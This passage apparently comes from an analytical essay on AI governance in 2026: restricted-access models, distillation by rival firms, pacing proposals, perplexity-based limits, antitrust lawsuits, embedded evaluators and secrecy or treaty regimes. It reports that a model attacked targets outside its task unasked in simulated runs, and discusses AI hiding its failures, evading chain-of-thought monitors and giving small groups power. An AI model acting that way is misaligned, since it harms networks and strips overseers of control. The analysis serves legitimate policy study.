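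Anthropic withheld the use of a model from the general public, including criminals, foreign intelligence services and many small organisations with software to protect. It kept using the model itself and shared it with Google, one of its closest competitors. Google was an excellent choice for protecting software, because billions of people use its browser and phone operating system.

Being left out can be expensive for a company whose competitor is on the list. *The “Safety” Cartel* describes an antitrust objection, published in April, that Glasswing might break the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. Glasswing's members share technical information and have exclusive access to a model that Anthropic considers far more capable than any public one. Critics have also accused AI companies of exaggerating security risks to justify limiting access.

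A court could decide the question without settling whether Anthropic's safety concern was sincere. Under the usual test, it would consider whether the cooperation was reasonably tied to its stated aim and whether the companies had arranged it to suit their competitive interests. Companies have little official guidance on how this test applies to them because, in December 2024, the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors. It had not replaced them when *The “Safety” Cartel* was written.

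### The restricted tier of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI divided access within a single product, GPT-6 Astra. It announced the model in September 2026 as its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Ordinary customers can use a version that refuses advanced requests about breaking into computers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

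This arrangement lets OpenAI sell most of Astra's abilities while restricting the ones it considers most dangerous. It suits a danger that comes from particular kinds of request, but would not suit a general improvement in reasoning or programming, which people use for almost everything, including building the next model.

Britain is the clearest example of an allied government with special access. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, examined both Mythos Preview and Astra. For Astra, it tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The institute doesn't build frontier models, so sharing with it is fairly safe even for someone who fears speeding up AI development, as long as it doesn't leak.

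The institute's results also show the limits of choosing users carefully. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was 6.3 per cent. The testers had removed safeguards that apply to ordinary users. But if a model behaves this way in a real network, choosing a trustworthy user won't prevent the damage.

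OpenAI did restrict itself to some extent. According to Reuters, in August it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. Of the three questions, the pause addresses the one about the holder's own use, which a list of approved customers could not address.

### Joint action against model copying

American developers have also cooperated to keep their models' abilities from Chinese companies. A company can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model can save a company much of the cost of developing the same abilities, even if it doesn't know how the competitor trained the model.

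In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it has a commercial interest in the dispute.

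Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Sharing can help because a company that Anthropic has blocked may open accounts with OpenAI. Uncertainty about antitrust law limited what the three companies were willing to share.

The three American companies' joint arrangement withholds answers that others could use as training data. Each company's terms of service prohibit all customers, including American rivals, from using a model's answers to build a competing model. The companies' joint enforcement concentrates on Chinese firms, however, and they remain free to compete with each other.

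Slower copying could still give American developers more time for safety work. It might also push the Chinese companies to invest more in their own research, making them harder to hold back later. The cooperation shows that close competitors can exchange useful information about a shared problem without revealing their training methods.

### What a trusted list can do

A trusted list works well against misuse because people differ greatly in whether they would attack a hospital's computers. People who train models differ much less in whether they would use a cheaper training method. For each recipient, the table compares the likely results of sharing a model that finds software weaknesses and of sharing a new training method.

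| Recipient | With the model | With the training method |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal gang | Breaks into computers | Can do little without a large computing cluster, but may sell it |
| A bank | Repairs its own systems | Has little use for it |
| Maintainers of free software | Repair programs that many others use | Have little use for it |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Tests it and warns others | Can judge how dangerous it is |
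| Google | Repairs software that billions of people use | Builds a stronger model sooner |

The gang is the worst recipient for the model, and Google is one of the best. For the training method, Google is probably the most dangerous recipient in the table. A ranking of recipients for one danger can therefore be almost the reverse of the ranking for the other. This is a practical example of the earlier problem that no developer is a safe recipient when every developer is a risk.

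Sharing for defence also has a benefit that sharing a training method lacks. Once Google repairs a weakness in its browser, the repair protects everyone who installs it, including people who never had access to Mythos Preview. The model's owner can eventually release it more safely, because attackers will find fewer weaknesses.

The two dangers overlap in a model like Mythos Preview. A system that can find and fix faults in an operating system can probably also help engineers write the software that trains the next AI model. Anthropic gave its partners access for security work, so it limits what they may do with the model as well as who may join. That limit is hard to enforce, because an engineer at Google who asks the model to repair a program might be working on a browser that billions of people use or on the code for the next version of Gemini.

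## The 2026 attempt to slow down by telling competitors more

MIRI, Conjecture and the large laboratories had tried to limit harm by telling outsiders less, but in 2026 several frontier developers began to argue that a slowdown would require them to tell competitors more. None wanted to slow down while a rival might be speeding up, so each needed a way to know how fast the others were going.

### The employees' letter

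On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Two days later, Notebookcheck counted 1,293 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

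Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reproduces much of the letter. The signatories wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country faced heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed for pacing.

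*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that endorses the request, points out that the signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. This probably made the letter easier to sign, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many employees wanted a slowdown that summer.

The American government had already delayed individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full launch of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Each of these measures held back only one company's products, but the signatories wanted a way to slow all the leading developers together.

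### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders would confirm that they had. He did not want companies to stop training.

Amodei's proposal for "embedded evaluators" would give an outside team, such as METR, lasting access to an AI company, much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared this to government supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

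In the next step, "democratic coordination", frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, they might limit the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A developer could hardly trust its competitors to keep to such limits without learning a good deal about what they were training.

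The last step, "global coordination", would have democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify it.

Amodei's plan would inform a few approved outsiders, then friendly competitors, and finally adversaries. Governments share classified information in much the same order, but they do so to let recipients use it in their own work. Under Amodei's plan, recipients would mainly use what they learned to check that a developer was keeping its promises.

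### Who agreed and who refused

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay within a day. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators. The three are close rivals, but support in principle required little of them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would slow down without assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. Both were preparing to go public, and AI stocks fell that week.

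In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should set its own pace. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic, which wanted to slow the race, was winning it.

President Trump rejected the warning behind the plan. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him calling the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". But at the end of September, he and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for independent reviews but doesn't specify how reviewers should carry them out.

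Chinese state media objected to the order of Amodei's steps, which left China until last. *China Daily* wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The complaint has some merit, since Amodei wanted to keep China behind while asking for its cooperation. That autumn the two governments took one small step towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would let each country warn the other about an accident without explaining how to build the system that caused it.

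### What OpenAI's scores measure

The prediction scores in Pachocki's essay of 22 November gave competitors something more specific. The measure is log-perplexity, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss.

A pretrained model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To test the model, researchers give it text it hasn't trained on and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The token's score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the score is close to zero when the model gave the token a high probability and rises as the probability falls. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 per cent, their scores are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. The average, 1.03, is the model's log-perplexity on that text.

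The table gives the figures from the essay, which OpenAI published on its website. The middle columns convert these figures, assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice in the field. The "typical probability" is a geometric average over all the tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
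| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% | Not yet known |

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next token as someone guessing a coin toss. The changes look small, and Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year before the model that scored 0.76 began to solve them. This is one company's account of its own models. Since other parts of their training changed too, it doesn't prove that better prediction caused the breakthrough.

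Pachocki's main worry is that the same thing could happen in AI research. He thinks AI could produce a rush of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring and controlling the models probably wouldn't keep up. OpenAI's scores already improved steeply in 2026. He attributes this mostly to long-term research and spending on computing, but says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

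### A common limit

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. After the first milestone, developers could set a further limit and repeat the process. He also wanted them to have shared rules for testing models in the 0.68–0.70 range by the time anyone first used one.

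He did not name a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* adds that the proposal leaves open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it. Developers could therefore support the idea without knowing how soon it would stop them.

The essay states four weaknesses of perplexity as a shared measure, and each could cause trouble for a limit.

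Developers' scores are hard to compare because they test on different text and train on different mixtures of data. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total log loss of 200. If one divides the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Measuring the error per character would remove the tokenization problem, but developers would still need to agree on which text to test on.

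Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. A regulator can't tell from a score of 0.70 whether a model could attack a hospital's computers. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers made the related point that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

The score also doesn't reflect improvements outside pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes models far more capable but leaves their perplexity unchanged. OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and can do much more. This seems to be the most serious of the four weaknesses, because a developer could obey a perplexity limit and still make its models considerably stronger. Pachocki partly allows for it by also basing the limits on other measurements.

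Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, though it must be above zero because some text is unpredictable. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. Near the floor, a small improvement in the score can therefore represent a large gain in capability, and a limit that looks cautious may take effect too late.

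A developer could also cheat by training its model on the test text, which would inflate its score, so OpenAI has good reason to test on private code. But competitors can't run a test they aren't allowed to see. An outside evaluator could perhaps keep the test text and run the test at every company.

### What competitors learn from the scores

The scores show where OpenAI stands but reveal almost nothing about its methods. Even the remark that research and computing drove most of the 2026 improvement is too general to help competitors copy them.

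Microsoft is the one developer that clearly followed. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the base version of MAI-2. This figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test data and its model divides text into tokens in the same way. Microsoft was behind by about 0.06, or three quarters of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test data a special case.

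No other laboratory's figures were available when the Hindustan Times reported on the essay, and Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published comparable ones by early December. This doesn't necessarily mean they refused. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and American securities law makes newly listed companies cautious about what they disclose.

OpenAI published its position before rivals had agreed how to respond, although agreeing first appears safer in the mathematical models. A competitor that learns it is slightly behind might hurry. Pachocki accepted the commercial cost because he thought shared safety measures were urgent, and because one developer had to publish first. Developers can't negotiate a limit on a measure that they all keep secret.

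A common limit would also affect leaders and followers differently. If developers set it at 0.70, OpenAI's model at 0.76 would be half as far from it as Microsoft's. The leader would have to stop first, and the others could catch up while it waited. This makes the proposal look less self-serving, at least if OpenAI is ahead. But if everyone reached the limit before the safety milestone was met, the race could resume when the limit was lifted, with no developer far enough ahead to have time to be careful.

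### Whether developers may agree to slow down

A slowdown agreement deliberately restricts competition, which American antitrust law generally assumes benefits the public. Holland & Knight's lawyers explain that under the Sherman Act, courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But courts condemn some agreements without any weighing, including price fixing and deals whose only purpose is to restrict output. They could treat a promise among AI companies to improve their products more slowly the same way.

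An agreement's wording and structure can therefore determine whether it survives a legal challenge. Companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable are in a much better legal position than companies that agree to slow down. The legally safest agreement leaves the pace of development unchanged, which is discouraging for anyone who fears acceleration.

Developers could try something in between, such as requiring a model that can break into software at a certain rate to pass specified safety tests before work on it continues. This resembles an ordinary product standard, but if no company could pass the tests, it would have the same effect as an agreement to stop.

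A 1978 Supreme Court decision makes a safety defence difficult. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument, holding in effect that competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The AI developers' argument is similar, even if the danger they describe is much greater. They would have a better chance if they argued that shared standards improve competition, for example by helping customers compare safe products, but that argument supports testing rules better than limits on capability.

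Amodei recognised the problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the industry's call for an exemption as a ruse. In a survey reported in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they describe. One expert warned that industries have often adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

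### The cartel objection

Critics also worry about who would profit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies because only large, established ones could afford to comply. It adds that Anthropic has ties to the evaluators the company favours. According to the magazine, METR received some of its money from the funder Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. The magazine also says Anthropic is paying Accenture, which owns another of these evaluators, $1 billion over five years.

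A slowdown could also suit the leaders because they could spend less on training while customers kept paying for existing models, with less fear that a rival would overtake them. The effect on newcomers is less certain, since a limit that constrains only the most advanced developers gives the rest time to catch up. Compliance costs are the stronger part of the objection, but lawmakers could reduce them by exempting small developers.

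Outsiders find it as hard to judge a company's motive for slowing down as its motive for keeping a method secret, so courts and regulators would do better to examine the terms of an agreement.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They argue that companies may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

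The plaintiffs' lead lawyer fears AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control its safety through private agreements. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to the July letter and treat the other executives' support for the essay as confirmation of a deal. They can also contrast the statements of two defendants, Amodei, who wrote that some coordination would need government help, and Altman, who said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption.

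On this evidence the case looks fairly weak. Four executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and none of their statements set a limit on anyone's output. Altman's remark was about giving the public confidence in AI safety, which could mean admitting evaluators and doesn't have to mean slowing down. The plaintiffs would also have to show what subscribers lost. Their case could become considerably stronger if a court ordered the companies to hand over their private messages to each other.

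Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because lawyers will advise executives to say less to each other. OpenAI chose on its own to publish its scores, which is easier to defend than a private exchange among competitors. A common limit would be harder to defend, because competitors would have to agree to it unless the government imposed it.

### Evaluators and trade secrets

Embedded evaluators could reduce the antitrust risk, because each company can admit them without making a deal with its rivals. They may also be able to vouch for a company without exposing its methods, depending on what they see and are allowed to publish.

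In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, as published by The Indian Express). The companies feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might take what they learned to a rival.

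Another person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports but said it normally removed confidential information. Evaluators could then disclose whether OpenAI had made major cuts.

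Most of the claims about the talks come from unnamed people, but there is other evidence of company control. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises the Reuters findings, adds that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The researchers maintained that their main conclusions remained intact. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for fully independent reviews and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

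Later that week Anthropic announced terms with METR that were more generous than the Reuters report had suggested. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR may question the redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

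Only METR had the employee-like access of Anthropic's top tier for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, started there by reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

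METR is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture (their internal design). Withholding the architecture protects knowledge of methods while still letting METR judge how capable and safe the models are. This is a sensible limit for pacing, but methods sometimes affect risk. If a new design let a model do most of its reasoning internally, without writing it out, chain-of-thought monitors would miss much of it, and an evaluator who couldn't examine the design might have trouble seeing why.

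Measures against leaks can also make it harder to compare companies. The companies and evaluators discussed a rule barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but pacing requires someone to judge whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping to the same limit. Separate teams could apply a common test and publish only the results, if each company allowed it.

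### What had changed by December 2026

On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay, which proposed a federal law requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the law might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The table lists such proposals separately from what governments and developers had already done.

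| Subject | Done by early December 2026 | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | METR works inside Anthropic; OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators | A legal duty for every frontier developer |
| Disclosure of position | OpenAI published its scores and Microsoft published one | A measure that works for all developers |
| Common limit | None | Pachocki's limit, with no number or date |
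| Waiting before a new model helps to build the next | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait | A wait of 60 to 90 days, set by law |
| Delay in training | Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | Safety thresholds that every developer must meet before going further |
| Antitrust | Consumers sued four developers | A narrow waiver or official guidance |
| China | Washington and Beijing took steps towards an incident hotline | An agreement on pace |

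Unlike secrecy rules, Anthropic's two delays restrict the company that has the knowledge. Both are short. One lasts 14 days, which Reuters, cited in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), notes is far less than Amodei wants the law to require. The other lasts six weeks and moved pretraining from November to January. Anthropic gave security and alignment as its reasons, and by announcing the delay it also told competitors something about its timetable.

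It is hard to know how much these delays will slow Anthropic down. A company can make up six weeks by using more chips or by improving the model after pretraining. Anthropic had told investors in its share sale documents that its call to pace the frontier did not describe its own development or release timelines. METR's staff may be able to check whether the company waits 14 days, but outsiders cannot tell when the next model would have arrived without the delays.

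## Proposals for a different boundary

Anthropic's delays in late 2026 applied only to Anthropic. Several writers have proposed rules for all developers, or at least all American ones, but disagree about whom the boundary should keep out and what the people inside it may do.

| Proposal | Whom it excludes | Who may still build stronger AI | Means of enforcement | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
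| Deny secrets to hostile states | China and other adversaries | Every American laboratory | Vetting, compartments, guarded data centres | Leaks, rediscovery, or a leader that spends its lead on racing |
| Merge Western developers | Everyone outside the project | The project, and countries that stay out | Government oversight of one organisation | A faster Chinese project, or leaders who abuse their power |
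| Restrict the research | Everyone | Nobody at the frontier | Training limits, chip inspections, legal penalties | Secret data centres and small experiments |
| Keep progress visible | Criminals and terrorists, who may not have the weights | Every developer, under outside scrutiny | Promises and legal duties to disclose | Hidden models, or readers who copy what they learn |
| Move effort away from risky research | Nobody | Every developer, with less effort on the riskiest work | Incentives and disclosure | Relabelled research, or a threshold set too high |

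### Keeping American secrets from China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for guarding AI methods like weapons secrets. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that China could easily steal both the weights of American models and the "algorithmic secrets" behind them. He wants to protect the secrets first because the weights of a model like GPT-4 would soon be out of date, while laboratories were already developing the methods they would use to build AGI.

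He estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. If American laboratories kept their methods secret, he thinks the advantage could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power, or two to four years of progress at that rate. He guesses that American export controls on chips raise Chinese laboratories' computing costs about threefold, so one year of leaked methods could cancel the controls' effect.

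Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough, few enough to vet and monitor. He points to trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. He thinks laboratories would also need state help to resist a determined foreign government. That help would include security clearances, secure offices, data centres cut off from outside networks, and limits on employees' freedom to leave.

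Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge. The trading firms are a fair counterexample, though they mostly face competitors rather than foreign intelligence agencies. Aschenbrenner predicted that poor security would leave American laboratories with only a short lead. Open-weight models were only a short way behind in 2026, but rediscovery could explain that as well as leaks could.

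Companies also resist strict security because it slows them down. According to the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, security experts at major laboratories assume that China has probably penetrated them already, but the measures that might stop it would make the laboratories fall behind competitors. Aschenbrenner replies that every laboratory should accept the same burden. He would rather America progress at 90 per cent of full speed and keep the results than at full speed and lose them.

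Someone who fears acceleration would see that slowdown as a benefit, but a small one. In the four-laboratory example, working at 90 per cent speed would postpone the discoverer's uncontrollable system from month 24 to about month 27, whereas using the new training method would bring it forward by a year.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. He suggests that the leader could spend an extra six months on alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend), but his security measures would not require it.

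### Merging the developers into one project

If Western governments combined their AI developers into one project, former domestic rivals could share a training method without helping a competitor. Allies could join too, unlike the British after 1946, when the United States restricted the sharing of nuclear information. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that combining the developers would probably do more harm than good.

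A merger would reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can compete with each other, and regulation might restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooled chips could speed up the Western project and give it a longer lead, so it could slow down later without losing that lead. In the four-laboratory example, where compute triples every year, suppose a merger doubled the compute available for one training run and nobody had the new method. The merged project would save almost eight months and could build the dangerous system in about month 16. Its lead over the hostile laboratory would grow from 12 months to about 20.

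If it then waited until month 24, it would have gained eight months for safety work without reducing its original lead. But if the hostile state pooled its own laboratories and also gained eight months, the lead would shrink back to 12 months and both systems could arrive sooner.

Forethought thinks China would probably speed up in response and might try harder to steal the weights. Western leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause. But a large government project could be bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. Forethought sees this as a reason the project might not stay ahead, but it would help slow AI down.

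The note's main objection is that a single project would make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize control of the United States, perhaps by giving the AI secret loyalties. The project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and it would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also probably work closely with the American government.

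Supporters of a merger could answer that governments can limit the project's role. For example, the project might do only pretraining and safety testing, and be required to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Forethought likes such designs but doubts that they are robust enough. A company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, but a government could change the project's rules once the project was powerful.

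How much weight someone gives this objection depends partly on how dangerous they think AI itself is. The note puts the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, and acknowledges that a larger risk might outweigh its concern about power. Even if the risk were larger, a merger would help only if it made development safer, and it might just produce one faster developer.

Forethought also suggests keeping several projects but requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable AI. This would avoid giving one organisation all the chips while still limiting what the discoverer could build.

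### Restricting the research for everyone

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, would go much further. It proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, until researchers could build superintelligence safely.

The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no approval. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the limit is below the training compute of 2025's frontier models. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, but could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

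Limits on computing alone would gradually stop working as better methods reduced the computing a model needs. If methods improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues also assume, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. The largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities has the computing power of 16 H100s. By the draft's estimate of its speed, that cluster would take two years to train the model at first, but only about nine days four years later. A single discovery can also reduce the computing needed suddenly, as the transformer did by about sevenfold.

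The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing it needs
- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or to get around the computing limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Governments would probably have to monitor the training method in the four-laboratory example, though officials would need to decide whether the saving was dramatic enough.

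### Why the draft treaty goes beyond secrecy

When an official classifies a training method, authorised people may still use and improve it. The draft treaty would stop even those people from doing the prohibited research. Governments also could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it.

Under the treaty, any training run above 10²² operations may use only techniques on an approved list. Even if the discoverer found its new method before the treaty took effect, or by accident afterwards, inspectors could still refuse to let it train a large model that way. The list therefore addresses harmful use by the discoverer itself, which secrecy does not prevent.

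Secrecy would still have a role, because each country would set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. The "born secret" rule, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, would suit this system better than it would suit the ban on research, because American nuclear secrecy restricts disclosure more than use.

The draft exempts research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, if the research doesn't advance general abilities. The technical body could also permit some larger training runs, such as those for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety evaluations. These exceptions would preserve many of AI's benefits, but a developer might try to present general research as medical research.

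### Catching secret research

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier progress. American and Chinese officials could therefore interview many of the people most able to break the rules, monitor where they work, and station auditors in the riskiest organisations. Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for finding hidden projects. He informally estimates that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

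Small experiments would be very hard to catch. About half the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, and the draft would allow twice that much hardware outside monitored facilities. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size.

He replies that many ideas work in small experiments but fail on a larger scale, so a secret team would eventually want a bigger cluster. If it used a monitored one, inspectors could review the training code and might recognise a new method. The team could avoid this if its government had a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. The problem would be harder still if AI could do most of the research, because the team would then need chips but few human experts, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

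Governments could also abuse the powers such a treaty requires, including monitoring researchers and checking what they publish. Scher and colleagues admit this, but argue that the present course is worse because the first superintelligence might give one to ten people unprecedented power. Readers who think superintelligence is far off will find this much less convincing, since they would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

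Under the draft, the United States would also give up the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to protect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss and don't claim that either government is ready to sign. They propose reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures.

### The case against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, once thought that openness would intensify the race, but he had changed his mind by April 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep the system secret for longer, even while it helps build its successors.

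A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the latest AI was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely trust a system they shouldn't. Some failures would lead an AI to hide them, and one such failure could be catastrophic once the AI had wide access and responsibility. If the AI did work as intended, the same small group might use it to seize power.

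He wants companies to publish the scores of their best internal models once those models reach agreed levels. They would also publish a "safety case" explaining why they believe they aren't endangering the public, and let employees criticise it openly. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models the companies were still using internally. The companies would keep the weights from terrorists and other dangerous users.

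Kokotajlo admits that some bad actors would learn certain things sooner through disclosure. He no longer thinks it would speed up rivals much, because he expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway, and Chinese spies to learn what is happening even if the American public doesn't. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

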